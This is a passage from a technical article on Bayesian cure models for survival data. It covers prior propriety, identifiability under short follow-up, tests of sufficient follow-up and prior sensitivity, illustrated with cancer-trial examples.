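The two models also differ in what their priors treat as unrelated to the cured share. In a mixture model, the prior on π is usually independent of the prior on the latency distribution S_u, while in a promotion-time model, the prior on θ is independent of the prior on F. If we hold F fixed and let π go to zero, the mean number of cells θ grows, and susceptible patients relapse sooner and sooner. A patient censored at t contributes exp(−θF(t)) = π^F(t) to the likelihood, and this goes to zero with π.

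In the earlier example, the cured share is 0.25, F(t) is 0.5, and S_u(t) is one third, so both models give a survival probability of 0.5 at t. If the cured share falls to one in a million, the mixture model with the same S_u gives one third, while the promotion-time model with the same F gives 0.001. If a few patients are still event-free at t, a survival probability of 0.001 is very implausible, but one third is still reasonable. In mixture terms, the flat prior on log θ therefore adds the assumption that very small cured shares go together with very early relapses. Ordinary data are inconsistent with that combination, so the posterior is proper.

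As θ grows, the likelihood can stay away from zero only if F shrinks, which happens as λ goes to minus infinity. Only the prior for λ can exclude this case. Even a flat prior on logit π gives a proper posterior in the promotion-time model if α is known, at least one patient has relapsed, there are no covariates, and λ has a normal prior.

A variant of the cell story isolates the difference. Cooner, Banerjee and colleagues (2007), in *Flexible Cure Rate Modeling Under Latent Activation Schemes*, let relapse wait for some number R of the N cells to produce a tumour. If R is always 1, this is the promotion-time model. Kim, Xi and Chen (2009), in *A New Latent Cure Rate Marker Model for Survival Data*, write out the case in which R is equally likely to be any number from 1 to N:

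S(t) = exp(−θ) + [1 − exp(−θ)] × [1 − F(t)]

If a cell of random rank triggers relapse, the number of cells still has a Poisson distribution, the cured share is still exp(−θ), and θ is still exp(x′β). But picking a rank at random amounts to picking a cell at random, so the timing of relapse among susceptible patients no longer depends on θ. The result is a mixture model with S_u = 1 − F, and a flat prior on β gives an improper posterior whatever the prior on F. If the last cell triggers relapse, an event's factor in the likelihood is θf(t) exp(−θ[1 − F(t)]), which again falls to zero as θ grows. Its integral over log θ is f(t)/[1 − F(t)], and for a fixed F the posterior is proper again. Whether a flat prior works therefore depends on which cell triggers relapse, which nobody observes and which can't be determined from a single group's survival curve.

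### A model with hidden risk groups

Kim, Xi and Chen's own model also assumes that each patient belongs to one of several hidden risk groups, each with its own θ. The covariates predict group membership through a multinomial logistic regression, and they speed up or slow down the promotion times through coefficients β. The event rate is constant within each of several time intervals.

Kim and colleagues prove that the posterior is proper with a flat prior on β and a prior on each interval's event rate that is flat on the log scale. The data must have strictly positive event times, at least one event in every interval, and one interval in which the covariate rows of the patients with events, together with a column of ones, have full rank. A flat prior on the log rate λ gave an improper posterior in the result above, but it works here because of the prior on θ. For the group with the largest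 θ, this prior must contain a factor exp(−bθ) with b positive. That factor keeps the cell count from going to infinity to compensate for ever slower growth, which is how the model would approach one without cure. The prior on the θs may still be improper, because the theorem lets it have infinite mass near zero.

They do need a proper prior on the coefficients for group membership. With a flat prior on that intercept, one of the groups could become empty while the likelihood stayed positive, the same problem that ruled out a flat prior in the mixture model. Accordingly, the normal prior in their application has a variance of 1,000 for β but only 3 for the membership coefficients.

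One study applied the model to 1,235 men who had surgery for prostate cancer, 261 of whom later had a recurrence, detected by the blood marker prostate-specific antigen. A model with three groups fitted best, with estimated cured shares of 94%, 35% and 9%. The prior guesses for these shares were 90%, 50% and 10%. Changing them to 70%, 50% and 30% moved no estimate by more than a percentage point, so the data strongly influenced the estimates. Even so, the 95% interval for the middle group ran from 6% to 63%.

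### Proper and still uninformed

The proof above replaced every censored patient's factor with 1, so the existence of the posterior depends on the relapses alone. But the evidence for cure comes from the patients who haven't relapsed, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that their data are informative.

An example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that seven of ten patients relapse, after 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.1 years, and the other three are relapse-free at five years. Set α = 1 and put a flat prior on log θ. We can then integrate θ out exactly, which leaves a likelihood for λ proportional to

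(product of f(t) over the events) / (sum of F(t) over all ten patients)^d

with d = 7. It peaks at a mean promotion time of about 1.7 years, where the cured share is around 30%. As λ goes to minus infinity, it levels off at a fifth of its peak. In the previous section's example of ten patients, the evidence for cure was stronger because we assumed that the latency distribution was known.

The posterior is proper for any proper prior on λ. The table shows what a normal prior with mean zero does.

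| Prior standard deviation of λ | Posterior probability that π is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 99% |
| Flat | No posterior |

In the promotion-time model, the problem with vague priors lies in λ, the speed of growth, rather than in the cured share. An analyst who has read that the model tolerates flat priors might well check only β and miss the problem. Tong's analysis of E1684 uses a standard deviation of 100 for λ, which would be a poor choice for ten patients but is much less of a concern with a large trial. If each of the ten patients above stood for ten patients with the same record, the peak would be about ten million times higher than the level stretch, and with a standard deviation of 100 the posterior probability of a cured share below 1% would be less than one in 10,000.

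A shorter study can satisfy every condition for a proper posterior and still provide almost no information about the cured share. Suppose that ten patients enter, one relapses after 0.2 years, and the analysis takes place when the other nine have each had three months of follow-up. With no covariates, one relapse is enough for a proper posterior. The posterior median of the cured share is 73% if we fix the mean promotion time at one year and 12% if we fix it at 7.4 years. The likelihood of the data, with θ integrated out, is only 7% higher at 7.4 years than at one year.

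## What can short follow-up reveal about the cured share?

In the example at the end of the last section, nine of ten patients were event-free after three months, and cured shares of 73% and 12% fitted the data almost equally well. A larger trial with the same three months of follow-up would estimate the survival curve over those months more precisely, but the cured share depends on where the curve goes afterwards.

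Statisticians call this an identification problem. The data identify a quantity if an unlimited number of cases would determine its exact value. If follow-up ends at τ, even unlimited cases would determine S(t) only up to τ.

### One curve, many cured shares

Solving the mixture model for the survival function of the susceptible gives

S_u(t) = [S(t) − π] / (1 − π)

For any π between 0 and S(τ), this formula gives an S_u that starts at 1, never rises, and is not below zero at τ, so it is a valid survival function up to τ. After τ, S_u can fall to zero in any way. Every π in this range therefore fits the data equally well. Values above S(τ) are impossible because they would make S_u negative at τ, so the data give only an upper limit on the cured share.

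Suppose that 21% of a large population have had the event by τ, so S(τ) = 0.79. These people are the susceptible share, 1 − π, multiplied by the fraction of the susceptible who have had the event by then:

0.21 = (1 − π)F_u(τ), so π = 1 − 0.21/F_u(τ)

| Fraction of the susceptible who have had the event, F_u(τ) | Cured share π | Share of the population still to have the event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
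| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0 |

In every row, 79% of the population is event-free at τ. The rows differ only in how much of the latency distribution lies beyond τ, where there are no data.

If two combinations of π and S_u give the same curve up to τ, they have the same likelihood, so their relative probability is the same after seeing the data as it was in the prior. Adding patients removes the uncertainty about the curve up to τ, but the posterior for π remains spread between 0 and 0.79, and the prior determines its shape.

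Short follow-up can also leave the difference in cured shares between two treatments uncertain. In *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models*, Torrini, Amico and colleagues (2026) prove that, under standard assumptions that randomisation helps to justify, the data identify each treatment's survival curve up to the end of observation. They identify the difference in cured shares only if observation lasts beyond the latest possible event among the susceptible under both treatments. If observation ends sooner, a drug that only delays relapse could produce the same two survival curves as one that cures. For example, if 79% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients are event-free when observation ends, the difference in cured shares (treated minus untreated) could be anything from −0.60 to 0.79.

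Sometimes information other than the survival times can show that a patient is cured. Torrini and colleagues analyse a French trial of breathing support after abdominal surgery, in which the event was reintubation or death within 30 days. They note that discharge from hospital can imply that a patient is out of danger, and they show how to include this in the likelihood. Each patient known to be cured in this way contributes a factor of π, which ordinary censored data lack.

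### What a parametric formula adds

Most analysts assume a formula for S_u, such as the exponential, so their estimate of π comes from the shape of the early curve.

In the 21% example, suppose the latency distribution is exponential. The formula then implies that 53.6% of the events before τ happen in the first half of follow-up if the cured share is 0.16. If the cured share is 0.50, 56.8% do, because the pool of susceptible people runs down faster. In a trial of 1,000 patients with 210 events, that is about 113 versus 119 events in the first half, and chance alone would typically move the count by about seven. An analysis using the exact event times would need roughly 3,500 patients to separate the two cured shares by two standard errors.

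That calculation assumes the exponential formula. The Weibull distribution equals the exponential when its shape is 1. Up to τ, a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.91 and a cured share of 0.16 stays within 0.3 percentage points of an exponential curve with a cured share of 0.50.

| Time | Event-free: exponential, π = 0.50 | Event-free: Weibull, π = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| τ/2 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| τ | 79.0% | 79.0% |
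| 2τ | 66.8% | 64.9% |
| 5τ | 53.3% | 40.2% |
| 10τ | 50.2% | 24.1% |
| Eventually | 50% | 16% |

Even doubling the follow-up would separate the curves by only two percentage points. An analyst who fits only the exponential model to a very large trial could report a cured share of 0.50 with a narrow interval. The interval would reflect the number of patients but not the larger uncertainty about whether the exponential model is right.

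Some papers say that cure models are identified and others warn that they are not, because the literature uses "identified" in two senses. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes both. In the first sense, a model is identified if different parameter values always give different survival curves over all of time. Mixture models with Weibull, gamma, lognormal or log-logistic latency distributions are identified in this sense, which ignores censoring. In the second sense, the distribution of the data actually collected must determine a single set of parameters. According to the tutorial, this requires follow-up beyond the last possible event among the susceptible.

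That requirement is stricter than is mathematically necessary for a fully parametric model. If the latency distribution is exponential, for example, an exactly known stretch of the curve determines π, even if it is short. But nobody knows the curve exactly or knows that the distribution is exponential, so the stricter requirement is safer.

Covariates can seem to identify π in a similar way. Li, Taylor and Sy (2001), in *Identifiability of cure models*, showed that the mixture model is identified in general, except when the latency distribution is the same for everybody and the cured share is an arbitrary function of a covariate. In that case, with short follow-up, the data determine only the product of the susceptible share and F_u(t) in each group. Halving the susceptible share in every group and doubling F_u up to τ therefore leaves every product unchanged, provided that F_u(τ) was at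 most one half.

A logistic regression breaks the tie, but only through its formula. Suppose patients receive a drug at doses 0, 1 and 2, and 10.8%, 20% and 29.2% of them have the event by τ. One explanation is that 27%, 50% and 73% are susceptible and that 40% of the susceptible have had the event. Another is that 10.8%, 20% and 29.2% are susceptible and all of them have already had it. On the logit scale, the susceptible shares in the first explanation are −1, 0 and 1, which lie on a straight line. In the second, they are −2.1, −1.4 and −0.9, which don't. A logistic regression that is linear in dose will therefore choose the first explanation and report that most of the events are still to come, although the only evidence for this is the assumed straight line. (The ratios between the groups' susceptible shares are the same in both explanations, so the data do identify those if the latency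 distribution is the same at every dose.)

Amico and Van Keilegom write that some proofs in work on identifiability before 2014 contained mistakes or did not cover the problem in full generality, and that a 2014 paper by Hanin and Huang improved on this work.

### Short follow-up in the promotion-time model

The promotion-time model has the same difficulty. Without covariates, data up to τ identify only the product θF(t), because a larger number of cells can offset slower growth.

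Lambert and Bremhorst (2018), in *Estimation and identification issues in the promotion time cure model*, worked out what this means when covariates can act in two places. In their model some covariates change the number of cells, θ, and some change the speed at which cells grow, with x₂ doing both:

θ = exp(β0 + β1x₁ + β2x₂)

F(t) = 1 − [1 − F0(t)]^exp(γ2x₂ + γ3x₃)

F0 is the distribution of promotion times for a patient whose covariates are all zero. Early in follow-up F0(t) is small, and for small values 1 − (1 − F0)^c is close to cF0. Making that replacement, and taking the logarithm of −log S(t), gives

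log[−log S(t)] ≈ [β0 + log F0(t)] + β1x₁ + (β2 + γ2)x₂ + γ3x₃

The left-hand side can be estimated from the data. On the right, the intercept β0, which sets the baseline cured share, appears only in a sum with log F0(t), and β2 appears only in a sum with γ2. Short follow-up can therefore show that x₂ makes relapse more common by a given date, but not whether x₂ makes patients less likely to be cured or makes the uncured relapse sooner. β1 and γ3 each appear separately, so they don't have this problem, provided the analyst already knows that x₁ affects only the number of cells and x₃ only their speed.

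Lambert and Bremhorst tested this by simulating 500 data sets of 500 patients for each of three lengths of follow-up. The true β0 was 0.75, which corresponds to a 12% cured share for a patient with average covariates. About 20% of all patients were cured. The prior for β0 was normal with mean 0.86 and standard deviation 0.335, to express the belief that the baseline cured share lay between 1% and 30%. The baseline hazard was a flexible smooth curve. Coverage in the table is the proportion of data sets whose 95% interval contained the true value.

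| Length of follow-up τ | F0(τ) | Average estimate of β0 | Coverage for β0 | Coverage for β0 + log F0(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.9995 | 0.759 | 94% | 94% |
| 15 | 0.937 | 0.718 | 88% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.591 | 73% | 95% |

The sum β0 + log F0(τ) is well estimated at every length of follow-up, as expected from the expansion. The intervals for β0 alone become steadily less reliable as follow-up shortens, even though the prior was centred close to the true value and the model family was correct. At the shortest follow-up, coverage was 87% with 300 patients and lower with 500.

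The estimates of β0 fell below the true value, to 0.591, even though the prior was centred above it, at 0.86. An estimate of 0.591 corresponds to a baseline cured share of about 16%. When data carry little information about a parameter, one expects its estimate to drift toward the centre of its prior, so something other than the prior on β0 was lowering the estimate.

The smoothing prior on the baseline hazard is a likely cause. Lambert and Bremhorst build the log baseline hazard from many small curves joined together, with a prior on their coefficients that discourages wiggles. They note that such a prior usually penalises second or third differences. A penalty on second differences favours a straight line, but the true log hazard in the simulation rises steeply and then flattens. Lowering θ can bring the fitted curve closer to a straight line. With a smaller θ, more of the promotion times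 have ended by τ, so fewer cells are left to produce the late events. This raises the late baseline hazard and straightens the curve.

In a rough calculation that requires the log hazard to be exactly straight, θ must be about 1.57 to match the true curve one third of the way through the shortest follow-up, two thirds of the way through, and at the end. That makes β0 about 0.45 and the baseline cured share 21%. The average estimate of β0, 0.591, lies between 0.45 and the truth, as it would if the smoothing prior strongly favoured a straight log hazard without requiring one. This explanation is plausible but untested. A penalty on third differences would favour a parabola and might shift the estimate differently. Repeating the simulation with other smoothing priors would test this. Lambert and Bremhorst attribute the error to the short follow-up and do not investigate its direction.

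Even an analyst who carefully examines the prior on the cured share can get an answer that depends on a technical setting elsewhere in the model.

Short follow-up also makes it harder to tell whether a covariate affects the number of cells or their speed. In a second set of simulations, Lambert and Bremhorst let every covariate act on both, as an analyst who didn't know the truth might. The covariate x₃ affected only the speed. At the shortest follow-up, with 500 patients, its estimated effect on the number of cells averaged −0.11 instead of zero, and the 95% intervals contained zero 90% of the time. A treatment that only slowed relapse could therefore look as if it cured a few people. For short follow-up, Lambert and Bremhorst recommend starting with an ordinary proportional hazards model, whose coefficients approximate the sums of the two effects, β + γ, and being cautious about any attempt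 to split those sums.

The next analysis used a trial of 888 patients with colon cancer, which tested the drugs levamisole and fluorouracil. About half of the patients had a recurrence, the last after 7.4 years, and follow-up ended at just over nine years. In the final model, the drug combination and a less extensive tumour each raised the cured share. Having more than two affected lymph nodes lowered it and led to earlier recurrences.

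To see the effect of shorter follow-up, Lambert and Bremhorst refitted the model to the same data cut off at one year, eighteen months, and so on up to nine years. With the early cut-offs, the two lymph-node effects were very uncertain, and when one estimate was too high the other tended to be too low. Their sum hardly changed with the length of follow-up. The effect of the drug combination was also stable and clear quite early.

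That last result is weaker than it looks. The final model lets treatment act only on the number of cells, and its estimated treatment effect was almost identical to that from an ordinary proportional hazards model, which doesn't require anyone to be cured. The early data showed that treated patients had fewer recurrences. The assumption that treatment acts only on θ turned this into an effect on cure, and Lambert and Bremhorst had chosen that assumption using all nine years of data, which someone analysing the trial after one year would not have had. The refits also tracked the covariate effects but not the intercept, so they don't show how the estimated cured share changed as follow-up grew.

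### Early warnings and a common constraint

Farewell's *Mixture models in survival analysis* (1986) examined how people were using such models and advocated looking at the whole likelihood function. For a cure model, one can do this by fixing π at a series of values, finding the best-fitting latency distribution for each, and plotting the resulting likelihood against π. In the 21% example with S_u unrestricted, the plot would be a horizontal line from 0 to 0.79, which a single best estimate with a standard error would hide. Maller and colleagues use the term "near non-identifiability" for the milder case, in which the likelihood surface is nearly flat and the estimates are imprecise.

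Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, cite Farewell's warning against using cure models indiscriminately. They ask for long follow-up, large samples, few patients lost to follow-up while events are still happening, and good empirical and biological evidence that some people are not susceptible.

Sy and Taylor's own method leaves the shape of the latency distribution open, so it needs a further assumption to estimate π. They force S_u to be zero after the last recorded event, which classifies everyone still under observation after that event as cured. Without this constraint, the likelihood was sometimes badly behaved even when follow-up was long. With it, the estimates were stable. In the 21% example, however, the constraint selects the bottom row of the table, with F_u(τ) = 1 and a cured share of 0.79. Sy and Taylor justify it by arguing that one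 should fit the model only when follow-up continues well beyond most of the events. Their simulations meet that condition, since follow-up lasted up to ten time units and the typical susceptible patient had the event after about one. In an immature trial, the same constraint will give an equally stable estimate, but of the share still event-free at the end of follow-up rather than the cured share.

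### Testing whether follow-up is long enough

In the 1990s, Maller and Zhou proposed that follow-up is sufficient if the longest possible observation time is at least as long as the longest possible time to the event among susceptible patients. The height of the Kaplan–Meier plateau then approaches the true cured share as the sample grows. With shorter follow-up, the plateau stays too high however many patients enrol.

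One can test the condition using the gap between the last recorded event and the last observation. If susceptible patients are still having events when the study closes, this gap will be very short in a large sample. A long gap suggests that the events have run out. Maller and Zhou count the events in a window of the same length as the gap, ending at the last event. A long gap makes the window wide, so it will usually contain many events. If the count is large enough, the test rejects the hypothesis that follow-up was insufficient.

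Mudunkotuwa and colleagues apply the test to one arm of a leukaemia trial, S1203, with 261 patients and 174 events. An event was death, relapse, or failure to reach remission after the initial treatment. The last event came after 4.60 years and the last observation after 7.28 years, 980 days later. The window covers the 980 days before the last event, from day 699 to day 1,679, and contains 19 events. This is above the critical value of 9.41, so follow-up is sufficient by this test. The curve levels off at 0.327, and a Weibull mixture model gives a cured share of 0.322, with a 95% interval from 0.266 to 0.383.

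In an earlier version of the test, analysts used the same count, N, to calculate (1 − N/n)ⁿ, where n is the number of patients, and judged follow-up sufficient when the result was below 0.05. This version wrongly found follow-up sufficient more often than its intended 5% error rate. The version based on N/n was harder to use at first because analysts had to find its critical values by simulation, but Maller and colleagues now give a formula for its distribution.

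Other tests take sufficient follow-up, rather than insufficient follow-up, as the null hypothesis. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) describe one in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*. They subtract the cured share estimated by a parametric mixture model from the final height of the Kaplan–Meier curve. If follow-up is long enough, both numbers estimate the true cured share π, so the difference should be near zero. A large positive difference suggests that the curve would fall further with longer follow-up. They judge the size of the difference by refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data.

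The choice of null hypothesis matters most for immature data. In a small, short trial, the parametric estimate of π is so imprecise that the difference may well fail to reach significance, and the test then retains the hypothesis of sufficient follow-up. Maller and Zhou start from the hypothesis of insufficient follow-up, so a lack of evidence leaves the follow-up classed as insufficient, which is the more cautious default.

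Silva-Resende and colleagues also estimate how much longer a study should run. The analyst chooses a tolerance, such as 1% of susceptible patients yet to have the event, and finds the time at which the fitted S_u falls to that level. The analyst can instead set a tolerance for the distance between the population curve and its plateau. That distance is (1 − π)S_u(t), so either tolerance can be converted into the other. For the leukaemia trial, the fitted Weibull S_u falls to 1% after about five years, well within the 7.28 years observed.

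When the data are immature, this calculation relies on the same extrapolation as the estimate of π. In the 21% example, under the exponential model with a cured share of 0.50, follow-up must be about 8 times as long as τ before all but 1% of the susceptible have had the event. Under the Weibull model with a cured share of 0.16, which fits practically as well, it must be about 21 times as long.

Selukar and Othus's RECeUS procedure assesses both whether anyone is cured and whether follow-up is adequate. The analyst fits several models with and without a cured group and selects the best using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. If the best model includes cure, the analyst checks that the estimated cured share is above 2.5% and that the ratio S_u(τ)/S(τ) is below 5%. For the leukaemia trial the ratio is 0.6%, so a cure model passes easily. In the 21% example the ratio would be 95%,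 89%, 73% or 0%, depending on the row of the table. The first three would fail and the last would pass, although the observed curve is the same in all four rows. The result is only as reliable as the estimate of S_u(τ), which comes from the fitted formula.

### What the tests cannot show

Maller and Zhou's condition, taken literally, fails for every standard parametric model because waiting times such as the exponential or Weibull have no upper limit, so no finite study is long enough. In practice, people accept follow-up that ends before a few susceptible patients have had the event. Yuen and Musta's test uses a tolerance that the analyst sets, and RECeUS uses a similar idea. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues report that there is no agreed limit on how far one can relax the condition and still trust the estimates.

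Whether the data appear to support a cure model can also depend on details that have little to do with biology. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a transplant study of 48 patients with at most 1.6 years of follow-up, in which the evidence for a cured group was limited. When they cut the data off at one year, both the curve and the tests supported a cure model. They suspect a change in the quality of reporting, since the trial followed patients actively for one year and relied on routine records afterwards. The default RECeUS calculation also evaluates S_u at the longest follow-up time of any patient, so one person observed for many years can make a study look mature even if most of the others left early.

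No test on data up to τ can rule out a late wave of events. Suppose that a trial lasts seven years and 40% of susceptible patients relapse only after twenty. The trial's data will have the same distribution as data from a population in which those patients are cured, so any test will declare follow-up sufficient equally often in both populations. Maller and Zhou's reasoning about the gap assumes that if susceptible patients remain, some of them will have events shortly before the study ends. That is reasonable for many cancers, but the assumption comes from knowledge of the disease.

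Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a study by Othus and others that fitted cure models to six cancer trials, each at two different lengths of follow-up. The early estimates of mean survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, and the direction of the difference was unpredictable. An analyst therefore can't correct for short follow-up by lowering the estimated cured share, even though the height of the Kaplan–Meier curve always overestimates π while susceptible patients remain.

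For this reason Mudunkotuwa and colleagues put clinical judgment before any plot or test. In the leukaemia example, they begin with doctors' usual view that adults who survive for five years are cured, although late relapses are possible. This view provides information about F_u from many earlier patients, some followed for much longer than any in the trial. Such information is needed even more when a trial has only one year of follow-up, and a Bayesian analysis has to express it as a prior.

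## How far does the prior on the cured share move the conclusions?

When follow-up is short, many cured shares fit the data equally well, so the prior determines which of them the posterior favors. The 21% example from the last section is simple enough that we can calculate the prior's effect exactly.

### Three priors and unlimited patients

Suppose a study is so large that we know exactly what share of people have had the event by τ. Call this share q, so that q = 0.21. As before,

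q = (1 − π)F_u(τ)

Give π a prior density p(π), and give F_u(τ) a uniform prior between 0 and 1, independent of π. For a fixed π, q is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 − π, so its density at 0.21 is 1/(1 − π). If 1 − π is below 0.21, there are too few susceptible people to produce that many events, and the density is zero. Bayes' theorem therefore gives

posterior density of π ∝ p(π) / (1 − π), for π between 0 and 0.79

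The factor 1/(1 − π) mildly favours larger cured shares, because a larger cured share narrows the range of q and makes each value in that range more probable.

With a uniform prior on π, the posterior is proportional to 1/(1 − π). This function's integral from 0 to 0.79 is −ln 0.21, or about 1.56, so the posterior mean is 1 − 0.79/1.56, or about 0.49. For other opinions we can use a beta prior, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to π^(a−1)(1 − π)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). A sceptic who expects about a tenth of people to be cured might choose Beta(1, 9), which gives a posterior proportional to (1 − π)⁷, with a mean of about 1/9. An optimist might choose Beta(9, 1), which gives a posterior proportional to π⁸/(1 − π).

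In a finite study, the sharp limit at 0.79 becomes gradual. If 21 of 100 patients have the event by τ, we multiply p(π)/(1 − π) by the probability that a Beta(22, 80) variable is below 1 − π.

| Prior on π | Prior mean | Posterior mean, 100 patients | Posterior mean, unlimited patients | 95% interval, unlimited patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.00 to 0.37 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.04 to 0.78 |
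| Beta(9, 1) | 0.9 | 0.742 | 0.725 | 0.56 to 0.79 |

Going from 100 patients to infinitely many changes each posterior mean by at most two percentage points. The sceptic's and the optimist's intervals don't overlap. The probability that most people are cured is 0.4% under the sceptic's prior, 56% under the uniform prior and 99% under the optimist's.

The data changed the optimist's view because the Beta(9, 1) prior put 88% of its mass on cured shares above 0.79, and the study ruled out that whole range. The sceptic's prior had almost no mass there, so the same evidence barely moved the sceptic's mean.

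### Long follow-up removes most of the difference

The prior on the cured share loses this influence when follow-up lasts longer than nearly all of the waiting times. *A Bayesian Prevalence Incidence Cure model for estimating survival* (Pitt and Goudie, 2026) compares three priors in that easier situation. The model is for health records in which some patients had already had the event when observation began, but not everyone was tested for it at the start. It therefore has three groups: people who already have the condition, people who will develop it, and the cured.

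The simulated women had a papillomavirus infection, and some later developed cell changes that can lead to cervical cancer. The cured were those who cleared the virus first. Among the susceptible, the median time to the cell changes was 22 months, and testing continued for up to 20 years, so nearly all of them had developed the changes by the end. The true cured share was 0.755 among women with strain 16 of the virus.

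The informative prior came from an earlier analysis of older women and was centred on a cured share of about 0.74. The vague prior was centred on equal thirds for the three groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for the log ratios between them. The misspecified prior had the same centre as the vague prior but a standard deviation of 0.31, so it was tightly concentrated around the wrong shares. The table gives the average estimate of the cured share over 500 simulated data sets and, in brackets, the proportion of 95% intervals that contained the true value.

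| Patients | Informative prior | Vague prior | Misspecified prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.727 (98%) | 0.668 (86%) | 0.518 (0%) |
| 400 | 0.728 (77%) | 0.745 (96%) | 0.693 (24%) |
| 4,000 | 0.740 (52%) | 0.756 (95%) | 0.746 (78%) |

The choice of prior moves the estimated cured share by 21 percentage points with 40 patients, but by less than two with 4,000. In the 21% example, adding patients did not reduce the prior's influence because nobody was followed for long enough.

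The informative prior did best of the three with 40 patients but had the worst coverage with 4,000, although its assumption about the cured share was good. The likely cause is that it allowed almost no difference between two strains of the virus in the ratio of cured women to future cases (a standard deviation of 0.05 around zero on the log scale). In the simulated population, the ratio for strain 18 was less than half that for strain 16. With 4,000 patients, the average estimate of the cured share for strain 18 was 0.804 against a true value of 0.756, and only 0.2% of the intervals contained the true value. A tight prior on a covariate effect can therefore bias the estimated cured share even when the prior for the baseline cured share is sensible.

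Pitt and Goudie also analysed 2,614 eyes under treatment for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina that harms eyesight. The event was reaching good eyesight, so the "cured" are the patients who never reach it despite treatment. The prior for their share was centred on about 12%. The posterior median was 18%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 20%, so the data had clearly moved the estimate away from the prior's centre. This was possible because, according to the fitted waiting times, only about 1% of the eyes that would eventually respond had yet to do so when observation ended at 48 months.

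### Borrowing from an earlier trial

With a power prior, analysts can raise or lower the influence of earlier data. In Tong's analysis of the melanoma trial E1684, the earlier data come from E1673, in which 393 of the 650 patients had died. The covariates are age, sex and performance status, which records whether a patient is fully active.

In the version with log-logistic promotion times, ignoring E1673 (a0 = 0) gives a coefficient for age of 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.015. Counting it in full (a0 = 1) gives 0.012, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.016. The coefficient for being female goes from −0.13 (−0.365 to 0.105) to −0.31 (−0.447 to −0.173). An analyst would therefore find clear effects of age and sex only by including the earlier trial. The coefficient for performance status changes sign, from −0.20 to 0.14, but remains uncertain throughout.

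A little borrowing is enough to change the first two conclusions. In the Weibull version, the intervals for age and sex include zero when a0 is about 0.06 and exclude it when a0 is about 0.21. A weight of 0.21 on 650 patients is roughly like adding 137 patients to the 284 in E1684's survival data.

These are covariate effects, which describe how the cured share differs between patients but not its level, and Tong does not report the cured share. For example, if the cured share among men were 0.40, the coefficient of −0.13 would put the share for otherwise similar women at 0.45, and −0.31 would put it at 0.51. The same coefficients would also fit a much lower or higher share among men.

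Tong's results with a0 unknown show that a technical choice can determine the amount of borrowing. With a beta prior for a0 centred on 0.5, the posterior mean of a0 was 0.03 when both of the prior's parameters were 49, and 0.21 when both were 399. These low means mostly result from the form of Tong's joint prior, not from disagreement between the two trials. The joint prior has no factor that rescales it for each value of a0. The logarithm of the earlier trial's likelihood is about −1,400, so every increase of 0.01 in a0 multiplies that trial's term in the posterior by about e⁻¹⁴, however well the trials agree.

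The size of that penalty depends on the unit of time. If we measure survival in months instead of years, the density for each of the 393 deaths shrinks by a factor of 12, and the log-likelihood falls by another 977. By a rough calculation, the posterior mean of 0.21 would drop to about 0.14, even though the data are the same. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend fixing a0 and choosing its value by how well the model fits. Their main reason is to save computation, but a fixed a0 also avoids this problem.

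Ibrahim and colleagues' own pair of trials, E1684 and E1690, gives an idea of how borrowing affects the cured share. For overall survival without interferon, the estimated cured share was 0.25 in E1684 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.41) and 0.49 in E1690 (0.36 to 0.60). They found age, stage of disease and other prognostic factors nearly identical in the two trials and could not explain the difference, but judged the trials compatible enough to combine.

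If we treat both estimates as normally distributed and weight E1684's precision by a0, the estimated cured share for untreated patients in E1690 is 0.49 when we ignore E1684 (a0 = 0), about 0.43 when we count it at half weight (a0 = 0.5), and about 0.39 when we count it in full (a0 = 1). These figures are approximate because they ignore the other parameters, but a prior based on patients in a closely matched trial can evidently move the estimate by ten percentage points.

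### A melanoma trial cut short

The most direct way to test an early estimate is to wait for more follow-up. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets* imitates this by cutting off a finished trial's data early and comparing the early estimates with the later ones.

The trial, CheckMate 067, randomised 945 patients with advanced, previously untreated melanoma to the immunotherapy drug ipilimumab, the immunotherapy drug nivolumab, or both. The main outcomes were progression-free survival, which ends when the disease progresses or the patient dies, and overall survival. All patients had at least 60 months of potential follow-up. An earlier analysis without priors had fitted separate mixture cure models to each arm and outcome, using several latency distributions.

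| Treatment | Cured share, overall survival | Cured share, progression-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab | 16% to 26% | 9% to 13% |
| Nivolumab | 38% to 46% | 29% to 33% |
| Both | 49% to 54% | 38% to 40% |

The ranges come from changing the latency distribution. For overall survival with ipilimumab, that choice changed the estimated cured share by ten percentage points even after five years.

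Progression happens earlier than death, so the data on it mature sooner, and the Bayesian model uses this by linking the two outcomes. For each treatment, the model draws the cured shares for the two outcomes from a normal distribution on the logit scale, centred on a common value. The two shares are equal if the distribution's standard deviation σ is zero, and the model estimates them almost separately if σ is large. For every treatment, the prior for the common value puts about 95% of its probability between 0.27 and 0.68, a range well above the progression-free estimates for ipilimumab.

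With all 60 months of data, linking the outcomes did not noticeably change the fitted curves. The common values remained uncertain, ranging from about 0.1 to 0.55 for ipilimumab and from 0.2 to 0.65 for the combination, because only two outcomes inform each one. The analysts note that the prior also kept the common value for ipilimumab away from zero, so it was closer to the overall-survival share than to the progression-free share.

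They then pretended that the trial had stopped at 12 months and at 30 months. The 12-month estimates for overall survival depended heavily on the model:

- When they fitted the outcomes separately with an exponential latency distribution, the cured share was too low at 12 months in every arm and rose toward its 60-month value.
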